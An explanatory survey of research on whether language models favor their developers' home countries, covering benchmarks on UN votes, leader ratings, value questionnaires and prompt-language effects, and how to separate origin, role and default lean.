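# Whether AI models favor their country of origin when they play national roles

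## What it means for a model to have an origin, a role and a side

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These programs run chatbots like ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Analysts also use them in international relations to assess crises or rehearse how a foreign government might respond to a proposal, which often requires the model to play the role of a country. Most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, so people who rely on them want to know whether a model built in one country portrays the other fairly.

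Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, gave four models 66 draft resolutions that had failed in the UN Security Council. The models included Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and GPT-4o-mini, from the American company OpenAI. Each model voted on every draft as the representative of each of the Council's five permanent members in turn: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, any of which can veto a draft. The researchers compared the models' votes with those the countries had cast. A model gained a point for voting yes where the country had voted no and half a point for a smaller error in that direction, and lost the same amounts for errors in the opposite direction.

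Qwen3 scored +7 as China and about +22 as the United States, so it made both countries more agreeable than they had been, especially the United States. GPT-4o-mini scored +16 as the United States and −30 as China, so it made China much less agreeable. Its American origin alone does not explain this result, because Llama 3.3, from the American company Meta, scored about +9 as China and +21 as the United States, almost the same as Qwen3. A score near zero would not prove that a model was accurate, since errors in opposite directions cancel out. Interpreting a test like this requires distinguishing where a model comes from, which role it is playing, and which side it takes when it has no role.

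### What "origin" covers

Developers build a model in two stages. They first train it on an enormous body of text until it predicts the next word well. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document in almost any voice but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they reward some answers over others so that the model learns when to help, when to decline and what tone to take. Both stages change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

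Researchers often assign the national role in a system prompt, a standing instruction that whoever runs the model places before the conversation. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights.

Some developers publish a model's weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run privately and train further. Fortune (2026) describes researchers who took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained it on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. Whether the resulting model is still American depends on what one thinks makes a model American.

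Training origin here means the country of a model's developer, with the data, staff and laws that come with it. Researchers usually reduce this to a single label. For example, *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025) assigns each model a home country based on where its developer is located. This is practical, but it groups together data, staff and laws, which may not all influence a model in the same direction.

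Training text is the least national part of a model's origin. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about half of the text on the internet is in English, and a Chinese developer that needs as much text as possible presumably uses a lot of it. American models also learn from Chinese text. According to Fortune, several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from media coordinated by the Chinese state, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%.

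The people who judge answers during post-training also influence the model. If they prefer a certain way of talking about authority or harm, the model will drift toward it. Company policy sets what they should look for, which topics the model should avoid and what counts as harmful. National law shapes that policy in turn. Chinese rules, for instance, require developers to build in socialist values. Even these more local influences can come from more than one country, since an American company can hire raters abroad and a Chinese company can copy a training recipe that Americans published.

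A model's origin is even harder to define when it was trained on another model's outputs. Developers use this method, called distillation, because a small model can learn cheaply from a large one's answers. Haslett and colleagues note OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek used data from GPT models in this way, and anecdotes in which DeepSeek identified itself as GPT-4. They suggest that a model trained this way might absorb the larger model's values along with its skills. If that happened, a model labeled Chinese would reflect the choices of raters and managers in California.

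A model's origin doesn't depend on the language of the prompt, since a user can write to Qwen in English or to GPT in Chinese. Lim and Röttger therefore treat prompt language and model origin as separate factors in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*.

### The national roles that researchers test

A national role is an instruction to speak, vote, argue or decide as a given country or as one of its officials or citizens. Researchers have mostly used four kinds, which differ in what counts as playing the role well.

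An advocate argues a country's case. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, assigned this role bluntly by telling models "You are a Chinese patriot" and having them judge historical disputes from the Chinese perspective. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*, set a more demanding task. They gave models a Security Council draft resolution, the result of the vote and any earlier speeches, and had them write the statement a particular country would deliver. They then measured how closely its wording and meaning resembled the real speech.

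The voting delegate has less room for style. The model reads a draft and picks yes, no or abstain, as in the opening case, and its choice is compared with the official record. Most votes are easy to predict, however. Of the 17,430 individual votes that Liang and colleagues collected, only 16 were against and 391 were abstentions, so a model that always voted yes would match almost 98% of them. Liang and colleagues therefore used measures that correct for the imbalance, such as balanced accuracy, which gives each type of vote equal weight. Choi and colleagues used only failed drafts, where countries had disagreed.

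In some studies, the model plays an ordinary citizen answering a survey. The prompt in *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) describes the model as "an average human being" born and living in a given country. Haslett and colleagues told ten Chinese and ten American models "You are a Chinese national", "You are an American national", or nothing about nationality, and compared the answers with those of thousands of real people. (For a second questionnaire, on moral values, the wording was "You are from China" or "You are from the USA".) National averages are an imprecise standard for judging these answers, because people within a country disagree. A model could match the average perfectly and still resemble few actual citizens. On the moral questionnaire, for example, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants.

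A model playing a crisis leader chooses actions and then has to deal with their consequences. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier simulation with eight "nation agents", each with its own identity and history. Over 14 simulated days, the agents responded to one another by choosing from 27 preset options, which ranged from negotiating to starting a war. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes simulated nuclear crises in which models played opposing leaders.

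*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) took its crisis scenarios from university teaching. Six models, including Qwen 3.5-Plus, read the same briefings and country profiles as the students had. In a scenario about Taiwan, they then chose economic, security and political actions for China, the United States, Taiwan and three other governments over two rounds. A single prompt cast the model as a think-tank analyst deciding for each government in turn, so no model played only China. The study had no historical record to check against and compared the models' choices with those of students at American universities. A model that matched the students on China therefore matched their idea of China, which may not be Beijing's.

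### Default lean, role fidelity and home bias

A model's default lean is the side it favors when it has no role. "Favors" describes the model's output and does not imply feeling or allegiance. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which swaps two countries' roles in a hypothetical scenario to see which one the model favors, also notes that favoring a country does not mean the model endorses it.

A researcher who wants to measure a model's default lean has to ask without assigning it a role. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four models the text of 5,555 UN General Assembly resolutions, told them not to assume that they represented any country, and had them answer "support", "abstain" or "oppose". He treats the result as the model's response under one fixed way of asking, since an update, another language or an added role could change it. He also warns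 against inferring a model's lean from its developer's home country.

Role fidelity measures how closely a model's conduct in a role matches what the real country or person does or would do. Much research on bias in machine learning assumes that a model should ideally treat all groups alike. Choi and colleagues argue that this makes little sense for states, which do behave differently. They base their definition of bias on fidelity instead, as the gap between a country's actual characteristics and the model's portrayal of it. By that definition, a model playing Russia is unbiased if it vetoes exactly the draft resolutions Russia vetoed, even if the result is unflattering.

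A model can lean strongly toward one side by default and still play an assigned role faithfully. For example, two hypothetical models could be tested on 100 disputes between the US and China on which both governments have published a position.

| | Sides with Washington when it has no role | Gives Beijing's real position when it speaks for Beijing | Gives Washington's real position when it speaks for Washington |
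|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 of 100 | 96 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| Model B | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 97 of 100 |

Model A leans heavily toward Washington but still plays Beijing almost perfectly, as a good trial lawyer can argue for a client she thinks is guilty. Model B appears neutral when it has no role, but when asked to play Beijing, it gives an answer that Beijing never gave in 30 disputes. Model A is therefore the worse choice for a newspaper that wants even-handed summaries, but the better one for a foreign ministry that wants to practice arguing against Beijing.

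Neither row shows home bias, which is favor toward the country of origin beyond what the role, the language and the facts explain. Suppose Model B is American and its 30 wrong answers all soften Beijing's position in Washington's favor. If Chinese models make the same 30 mistakes, American origin cannot be the cause; perhaps the training text the models share covers Washington's positions better. If Chinese models given the same prompts in the same language make only five, home bias becomes a plausible explanation.

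*The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* puts this double comparison into a regression on the press-freedom scores that models give to countries. One term marks whether the country is the model's home, another marks which model gave the score, and a coefficient γ on their product measures home bias. A positive γ means that a model scores its own country higher than its scores for other countries and other models' scores for that country would predict. The model may still score other countries higher than its own. A negative γ means that it scores its own country lower than predicted. A Chinese model could therefore favor the United States overall and still have a home bias, if it favored the United States less than other models did, a possibility that everyday talk of "pro-American" and "pro-Chinese" models tends to miss.

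### Taking a side and getting a fact wrong

Some answers that sound partisan are simply factual errors. In June 1989, Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing, in and around Tiananmen Square, and witnesses and journalists documented the killings. A model that denies them is wrong, regardless of which government the denial favors.

A model leans toward one side if it regularly prefers one government's account of a dispute. Salnikov and colleagues tested for this by writing a neutral description and two national viewpoints for each of 109 historical events, then letting the model choose one viewpoint, both or neither. For the Greek Civil War of 1946–1949, the American viewpoint is that the United States was helping a government defend democracy, while the Soviet viewpoint is that Western powers were interfering with a popular movement for independence. Both viewpoints include the war and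 the outside support for one side, but they differ on what that support meant.

It is not always easy to tell whether a model favors a side or prefers the more accurate account. If one of two viewpoints leaves out something important, a model may prefer the other because it is more accurate. Salnikov and colleagues drafted some of their descriptions and viewpoints with language models and then revised them by hand, so some pairs may be lopsided. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) separates factual questions from opinion-based and normative ones, but counts agreement with official Chinese positions and narratives as one form of "pro-China lean". That works for contested matters, but on a question of fact the official position may be true, in which case a model that agrees with it is answering correctly.

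It is harder to tell whether a model has taken a side when it stays silent. CBS News, in *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, reported that Qwen "has no memory of Tiananmen Square". A model that declines to discuss an event makes no false claim and endorses no account of it. But if the topics it avoids are always ones that one government wants avoided, its silence helps that government, and a test that scores only the answers it receives will miss this.

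A role changes how a model's false statements should be judged. A state narrative, meaning a government's official account of an event or dispute, may contain falsehoods, and a model that plays the government's spokesman faithfully will repeat them. Repeating them is part of playing the role well, and becomes the model's own error only if it continues after the role has ended. A transcript of a model defending Beijing or Washington therefore reveals little unless the reader knows what instruction came before it.

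### Four views

Researchers and commentators explain the national pattern in models' answers in four main ways. The first is that models favor their country of origin. The second is that most models lean toward the West wherever they come from. The third is that state content rules produce what looks like national loyalty by making models avoid some subjects and give approved answers on others. The fourth is that models argue for whichever country they are assigned to represent.

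## The view that models favor the country where they were built

People who hold this view argue that a model's developers live in a particular country and work under its laws, so their choices should pull the model toward that country's outlook, whether or not anyone intends it. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) state this conclusion in the title of their paper, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, which *npj Artificial Intelligence* published in 2026. The title of Manor's *AI's Country-of-Origin Effect* (2025) borrows a term from marketing research, where a "Made in Germany" label makes people think better of a product. Manor concludes that AI models are "an extension of state power".

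News coverage mostly applies the idea to Chinese models. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026), for example, warned that people who ask DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models about China or the United States may get answers favorable to Beijing. But the view applies equally to American and French models, so the evidence has to hold for them too. Most of that evidence comes from tests that gave the models no national role, so it concerns how they lean by default.

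### What models write about the same events and people

Manor asked ChatGPT, Mistral and DeepSeek why America supports Ukraine in its war with Russia. All three mentioned the postwar international order and the wish to weaken Russia, but their wording differed. Mistral, a French model, called the invasion "brutal" and wrote far more about Europe than ChatGPT did. DeepSeek wrote that the United States could weaken a rival without "risking a single American soldier". ChatGPT and DeepSeek brought up a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which ChatGPT described as a threat to global stability and DeepSeek as a challenge to American dominance.

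Manor reads these answers as American, European and Chinese outlooks, but parts of them don't fit that reading. ChatGPT listed the profits of American arms companies among the reasons for US support. The French model gave the most flattering account of the United States. DeepSeek cited "well-documented evidence of Russian war crimes" and accused Russia of energy blackmail, although Russia is China's partner. Manor attributes this to Russia also being a potential rival of China, but reasoning this loose could count almost any answer as Chinese. Manor also asked only one question and did not report which versions of the models answered it.

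StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking organization, describes an Estonian report that includes DeepSeek's answer to a question about the atrocities in Bucha, a Ukrainian town where Russian troops killed civilians in 2022. The answer mentioned international concern in vague terms and then added that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue", although the question was not about China. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares that model with OpenAI's o3-mini-high and reports bias, particularly from DeepSeek-R1, in answers about culture and lifestyle as well as politics.

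Anecdotes like these cannot show how common the pattern is. To look for it more broadly, Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models to "tell me about" each of 3,991 politicians, activists, soldiers and other public figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages the model supported. An ordinary user might well type this request, and it contains no sign of a political test. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description, said that "someone" had written it, and had the model rate the writer's attitude toward the person on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The researchers then used GPT-4 to tag each public figure with political positions, such as support for the European Union or opposition to China, and averaged the ratings for each tag.

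The ratings differed by region. Western models gave relatively high ratings to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Models from Chinese developers gave particularly low ratings to people tagged as critical of China. Russian models favored people associated with Russia and the Soviet Union, though they also gave relatively high ratings both to people tagged as friendly to the United States and to people tagged as hostile to it. The contrast was sharpest between Chinese models prompted in Chinese (Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek V2.5, Baichuan 2 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 Turbo) and American models prompted in English (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini Exp 1114, Grok 1.5 Beta, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2). The people whom the American models rated much higher were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Those whom the Chinese models rated much higher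 were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

Having each model rate its own text can hide part of the model's lean. If a model writes a glowing biography of a Chinese leader and treats that tone as normal for Chinese leaders, it will rate the text "neutral."

### Separating origin from language

Comparing Chinese models in Chinese with American models in English varies both the developer's country and the language. Buyl and colleagues present the difference as a compound effect, and they note that the divide between regions generally resembles the divide between the regions' dominant languages. Their broader regional averages don't fully separate the two factors either, because the models supported different languages. Chinese accounted for four of the 12 combinations of model and language from Chinese developers, but only about one in eight from Western developers. Some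 of the apparent influence of Chinese developers could therefore come from the Chinese language.

Lim and Röttger designed their study to separate them. They collected 13,374 news articles, grouped them by subject and picked 60 political issues. The 30 issues about China came from American news and the 30 about the United States came from Chinese news. They inserted each issue into 100 ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to one's boss or the plot of a novel. They used three framings of each issue and wrote the requests in both English and Chinese, for a total of 36,000 prompts. They gave all the prompts to GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each response as supportive, neutral or critical of the issue, or as a refusal. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed best with human annotators on a sample of 500 responses.

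Subtracting the percentage of critical answers from the percentage of supportive ones gives a rough net score for each model.

| | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
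| Qwen3 (China) | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

In every column, both models from the country under discussion score higher than both models from the other country. This is the best evidence for the view, because the pattern holds for both countries and when the language stays the same. A model that wrote more cheerfully in general would score higher than the others on both countries, and none of these four does.

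In the same table, the models' scores depended heavily on the language of the prompt. In English, all four models, including the two Chinese ones, wrote more critically than supportively about the China issues, and the average gap between Chinese and American models was only about 9 points. With Chinese prompts, the American models' scores rose by an average of 26 points and the Chinese models' by 42. GPT-4o-mini was more favorable on China issues in Chinese than DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3 was in English.

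Lim and Röttger compared the effects of language and model origin using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of answers are and is zero when the proportions of each kind of answer are identical. The average divergence was 0.0663 when the language changed and 0.0559 when the origin changed. Language mattered more on many China issues, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance and China's handling of COVID-19, while origin mattered more on several American ones, including US influence in Latin America and the US response to the 2023 Houthi attacks in the Red Sea.

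The choice of issues makes the scores harder to interpret. The American set includes panda diplomacy and closer ties between China and Russia in opposition to the United States, because Chinese news about America covered them. An essay supporting either of these does not help the United States, which may be why the American models' scores on "US issues" rose when the prompts were in Chinese. The China set includes cyber-espionage and the fentanyl trade, which few writers would support. Comparing the models is more informative than looking at any single score, since all four wrote about the same issues.

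A model can answer similarly in two languages and still not be neutral. *Cross-Model Audit* points out that DeepSeek V4 Pro is favorable in both Chinese and English, so a test that only compares its answers in the two languages would miss its lean. The audit compares the answers of nine models in the same language, using 828 prompts about the leaders, governments and institutions of six countries. Two other models judge which answer in each pair is more favorable, and a statistical model turns these judgments into ratings, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses.

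*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found some evidence that models favor the dominant language of their origin, Chinese or English, when information in two languages conflicts. But models of both origins tended to favor Chinese and disfavor Russian, so the finding is weak support for the view that models favor the country where they were built.

### How much models from one country have in common

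If a country strongly shaped its models, those models should resemble one another. Ozerov tested a much larger and newer set of models in October 2026 for Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. The models answered hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China in their own words, and each received a score for "pro-China lean" from −1 to +1.

The score counts answers that agree with official positions, describe the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective," or favor government authority on a question of values. Mixed answers score zero. Readers of the results can choose whether a refusal scores zero, scores +1 or is excluded, and this choice matters for models that refuse often. If refusals score +1, a model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen gets the same score as one that praises the Chinese government.

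The scale's viewpoint is explicit, but it limits what the scores can show. A model that prefers strong government everywhere would score as pro-China even if it didn't favor China in particular. The scale also has no American counterpart, so it cannot show whether an American model with a low score favors the United States, criticizes all governments freely or describes China accurately.

Ozerov's chart appears to list the 25 models from most to least pro-China, and both ends of the list fit the view that models favor the country where they were built. The first six models are Chinese: DeepSeek R1, Qwen3.8 Max, Hy4 Preview, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. The last five are American: Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7.

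The models in the middle of the chart are less clearly sorted by country. Solar Pro 4, a South Korean model, comes before four Chinese ones: Step 5 Preview, MiniMax M3, Ling 3.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro. The American Laguna S 2.1 comes before Ling 3.1 Flash, and two more American models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Gemini 4 Argon, come before MiMo V2.6 Pro. By this measure, Gemini 4 Argon leans more toward China than MiMo does, so a buyer who chose it to avoid a Chinese model would have ended up with a stronger pro-China lean.

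Chinese models also sometimes criticize Beijing. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and wrote that the United Nations, journalists and others had documented the violations extensively. Some models from other countries occasionally repeated official Chinese narratives. Refusals don't explain most of Chinese models' lean toward Beijing. DeepSeek's latest model often refuses political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely do, and they often endorse Beijing's official positions instead.

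*Poli-Bias* finds a similar split by company when it swaps the aggressor and the victim in hypothetical legal cases. It scores each pair of answers from 0 to 15 by how differently the model treated the two countries. Cases involving China scored higher than the other real conflicts and rivalries in the test, by 1.63 points for Qwen3.5-122B and 2.43 points for Qwen3.5-397B. The gap was at most 0.55 points for the other five models, including MiniMax-M2.7, which is also Chinese. The scores don't show which country benefited, but they suggest that whatever makes Qwen treat China differently is not common to all Chinese developers.

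Buyl and colleagues had already found such differences in older models. Prompted in Chinese, Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 Turbo and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 fell on opposite sides of the Chinese group in how much they favored China and Russia over the United States and Europe. The researchers suggest this is because Baidu builds for customers at home, while Alibaba wants Qwen to do well on international leaderboards. American models prompted in English also differed. Gemini Exp 1114 favored people associated with inclusion, equity and sustainability, while Grok 1.5 Beta favored those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were closer to Grok, and Meta's Llama models were closer to Gemini.

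### What changes one model's answers

A model's lean also depends on the language and script of the question. Ozerov found that most models, American ones included, gave answers more favorable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and that this difference was much larger in Chinese models. Models also leaned slightly more toward Beijing in the Simplified characters of mainland China than in the Traditional characters used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

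Ozerov suspected that models were using the language to guess what kind of answer the reader expected. To test this, he added a system prompt saying that a company was using the model internally. The prompt placed the company in the United States, mainland China, Russia or Taiwan, or gave no location. Some models gave answers more favorable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States, and an American location generally reduced the pro-China lean. The weights did not change between prompts, so the models were adjusting their answers to the supposed audience.

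When Ozerov required a yes-or-no answer, the results also changed, sometimes substantially, and the models reasoned much more about which response the test expected. This makes it hard to describe a model's lean with one number, because many studies use multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions while most users ask for prose.

Ozerov also ran Chinese models inside Pi and DeepSeek's harness, two programs that let a model work as a coding agent. There, the models typically refused less, endorsed official positions less and showed a weaker overall lean. This is possibly because the programs' long technical instructions make the context less like the conversations in which the models learned their political answers, but the test doesn't establish this.

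Some of the lean persists when a model's setting or even its owner changes. Ozerov found that some further-trained versions of Qwen leaned less toward China, though the original lean could still reappear. IANS's *Biased Chinese AI models gain ground as firms look to cut costs* (2026) summarizes an Australian report on decision models, which businesses use for automatic choices such as screening job applicants. According to that report, decision models built on Chinese models tended not to choose candidates who supported independence for Xinjiang and were likely to remove jokes about Xi Jinping from a discussion board. The report found this bias even when a Western company had made the final model.

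### American and European leans

The same questions apply to American models. In Lim and Röttger's results, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 were more favorable than the Chinese models on American issues and less favorable on Chinese ones, whichever language the prompt used. If these results show that DeepSeek-V3 has a Chinese lean, they also show that Llama 3.3 has an American one. They measure only the distance between the two groups, so they can't establish where a fair answer would fall.

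Judging which model is biased requires looking at the facts of each issue. The Chinese government's treatment of the Uyghurs is extensively documented, so when an American model is critical and a Chinese model neutral, the American model may simply be more accurate. US support for coups and military governments in Latin America is also well documented, so a more favorable answer from an American model on US influence there needs justification. Buyl and colleagues avoid the problem by not saying which models are neutral. They argue that neutrality is itself a cultural idea, which is reasonable for values but doesn't address questions that have a correct answer.

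In Europe, the lean sometimes depends on the prompt language. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) measured how much 14 models favored France and other countries when prompted in English, French and Chinese. Mistral leaned toward France when prompted in French. On a scale where zero is neutral, no other model scored above +0.57 for France in any language, while Qwen scored +2.91 for China in English. French prompts also made all four Chinese models less favorable to China. In Buyl and colleagues' results, Teuken 7B, a German-made model whose developers wanted it to reflect European values, stood out for its position well toward the progressive end when prompted in French and Spanish.

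### From a difference in averages to loyalty

A loyal model sides with a country because that country is its own, and does so with some consistency across situations. This is true even if "loyal" describes only behavior, so a different average for the model's group is not enough to call the model loyal.

A broader political outlook would explain some of the evidence equally well. In Buyl and colleagues' study, Chinese models prompted in Chinese gave more favorable ratings to Soviet, North Korean and Russian leaders, as well as Chinese ones. A model that had learned to favor established governments over dissidents would produce the same pattern without favoring China in particular. In the same data, the dimension running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism accounted for 54.7% of the variation in the models' ratings, while the dimension most related to China accounted for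 11.3%.

An average also reveals little about a particular model. The Chinese models in Ozerov's chart range from first place to fourteenth, so knowing that a model is Chinese is a reason to test it but can't replace the test. Lim and Röttger had only two models from each country, and they warn that their claims about origin are descriptive because they could not separate origin from the makeup of the training data. With two companies from each country, a difference between countries could also be a difference between companies.

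The effect of the stated audience is harder to interpret. If a model's answers become less favorable to Beijing when it is told that an American company is using it, the model does not look especially loyal. But human diplomats also soften their language abroad without changing sides. It would count against loyalty if a model dropped its home country's position when that position mattered.

Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *PowerBench*, which looked at whom models help. They asked 12 American and 12 Chinese models for help with gaining power, taking it from someone else or making someone else lose it. A system prompt stated the user's country, the request named the other party's nationality, and the researchers then swapped the two nationalities. If models favored their home countries, American models should have been more willing to help an American take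 power from a Chinese rival, and Chinese models more willing to help a Chinese user take power from an American.

Martorell and colleagues detected no difference between American and Chinese models in the direction of their national biases, though they had expected models to favor the country where they were built. Models from both countries were less willing to help American users take power from others than to help others take power from Americans, but they favored the United States when it would gain power at nobody's expense. The effects were small, with refusal rates in the US–China comparisons differing by no more than 1.7 percentage points. A study of 24 models could miss a modest difference based on country of origin.

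The test also defined favoritism narrowly. It counted any response with significant useful content as help, so it could not detect whether a model that helped both sides equally often gave its own country better advice. It was also run in English with the models' reasoning turned off.

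## The view that most models lean toward the West wherever they were built

Chinese and American developers train their models on many of the same web pages. People who think most models lean toward the West argue that this shared text gives the models a common outlook, which a developer's nationality changes only a little. Salnikov and colleagues found that even GigaChat, a Russian model, favored American accounts of historical disputes. AIRI, a Russian research institute that hosts the project's website, attributes such results to "predominantly Western-centric" training data.

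A model can lean toward the West by answering moral questions as Westerners do, favoring Western leaders, voting as Western governments do, or rating a proposal as more trustworthy when a Western government supports it. Some models lean toward the West in one of these ways and away from it in another.

### Shared text and borrowed answers

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is a standard source of training text. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used it for an early model, and that about 46% of the archive's documents are in English and less than 6% are in Chinese. Developers choose how much of each language to keep, so the final training mix can differ from these shares.

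Models also learn from one another's answers. DeepSeek disputes the claim that it deliberately copied OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), its researchers told the referees of their paper on R1, a reasoning model, that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models. They acknowledged that they had trained R1's base model on the web, which already contained AI-generated text. According to the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a center that studies large AI models, the company trained that base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers".

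Values can spread this way even when the answers have nothing to do with politics. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers trained some "teacher" models to favor one group's opinions and others to favor an opposing group's. They then trained "student" models only on the teachers' answers to unrelated tasks, such as general-knowledge questions. On average, the students still moved toward their own teachers' values. The experiment doesn't show how much of DeepSeek's outlook came from GPT, and stray answers on the web are a much weaker influence than training only on a teacher's output.

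### Answers to questions about values

The best evidence for a shared Western outlook comes from questionnaires. Haslett and colleagues found that all 20 of their models, including the ten Chinese ones, answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is higher when two sets of answers rate the same items relatively high and low. On the World Values Survey, the models' similarity to Chinese respondents was about 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. On the moral questionnaire, origin made no detectable difference when the models were not assigned a nationality.

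A few topics account for much of the gap. The models and the Americans gave high ratings to statements about caring for others. They also rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did. Haslett and colleagues suggest that the common practice of training assistants to be "harmless" encourages some of these answers. If so, a Chinese company that adopts the practice would get those answers from its models too.

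*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with six countries on several cultural dimensions. DeepSeek V3.1 was the closest to the United States, and DeepSeek's models were the farthest from China. However, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4, both American, strongly resembled Iran, which suggests some caution in treating these scores as signs of a national culture. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), Chinese prompts and instructions to answer as a Chinese person moved models toward China but never brought them closer to China than to the United States.

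Not every test of values finds a lean toward the West. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) used debate statements to test Chinese models in Chinese and American models in English. Together, Qwen and DeepSeek closely reflected Chinese values, with Qwen matching them on every dimension and DeepSeek diverging on some. The language used may explain part of the match.

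### Ratings of world leaders

In March 2025, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral rate six leaders on a five-point scale for their handling of the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. All four rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negatively. Only DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping favorably overall, but it scored him slightly below neutral on human rights and consistently rated Macron higher.

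These ratings support both the Western-lean view and the home-bias view, depending on which ones are compared. DeepSeek rates the French president above the Chinese one, which is hard to explain if the model simply favors its home country. Chang and colleagues call this comparison within one model absolute bias. DeepSeek also rates Xi significantly higher than the other three models do, which they call relative bias. A shared Western lean could set the general level of the ratings, and DeepSeek's Chinese origin could then raise Xi's score, but not enough to put him first.

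DeepSeek also rated Putin significantly higher than the Western models did, which home bias doesn't explain. Mistral, a French model, rated Macron no higher than the other models did. When the models rated places, all four put Russia and China lowest, and DeepSeek gave its highest ratings to Taiwan and Japan.

DeepSeek rated Xi and China more favorably in simplified Chinese than in English. GPT-4o's ratings varied similarly between languages, although it rated Xi much lower than DeepSeek did. Chinese-language text therefore probably contributed to the increase, as well as Chinese ownership. Content rules may also matter. DeepSeek's written reasoning about Xi included a reminder to avoid commenting on domestic policies, and its answer then pledged support for Xi's leadership.

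A favorable view of a leader can also make a model more likely to accept false claims that flatter that leader. Chang and colleagues told DeepSeek and GPT-4o what opinion to hold of each leader, then asked whether they agreed with various false claims. The more favorable the assigned opinion, the more the models agreed with the flattering ones, such as the claim that Putin had knelt before Xi.

Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, covered many more leaders. They asked eight models 39 questions, adapted from opinion polls, about the leader of each of 197 countries. They averaged the answers into a score from −1 to +1 and used data from V-Dem, a Swedish research institute, to classify the leaders as democratic or authoritarian. This table shows how much higher democratic leaders scored, on average, than authoritarian ones.

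| | In English | In Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (US) | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (US) | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (US) | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Grok 3 Beta (US) | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3 (China) | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 (China) | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Ministral-8B (France) | 0.19 | 0.04 |

In English, both Chinese models favored democratic leaders by a wider margin than four of the five American models did. In Mandarin, the margin shrank for six of the eight models, most of all for the French one. Claude and Grok refused often enough to make their scores less informative. The democratic group includes the leaders of countries like Japan and Botswana, so a preference for democratic leaders is not quite a preference for the West.

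Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also used the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire that measures authoritarian attitudes with 30 statements on topics such as obedience and honor. All eight models scored on the non-authoritarian side in English, and all scored higher in Mandarin. The increase was statistically significant for four models, none of them Chinese.

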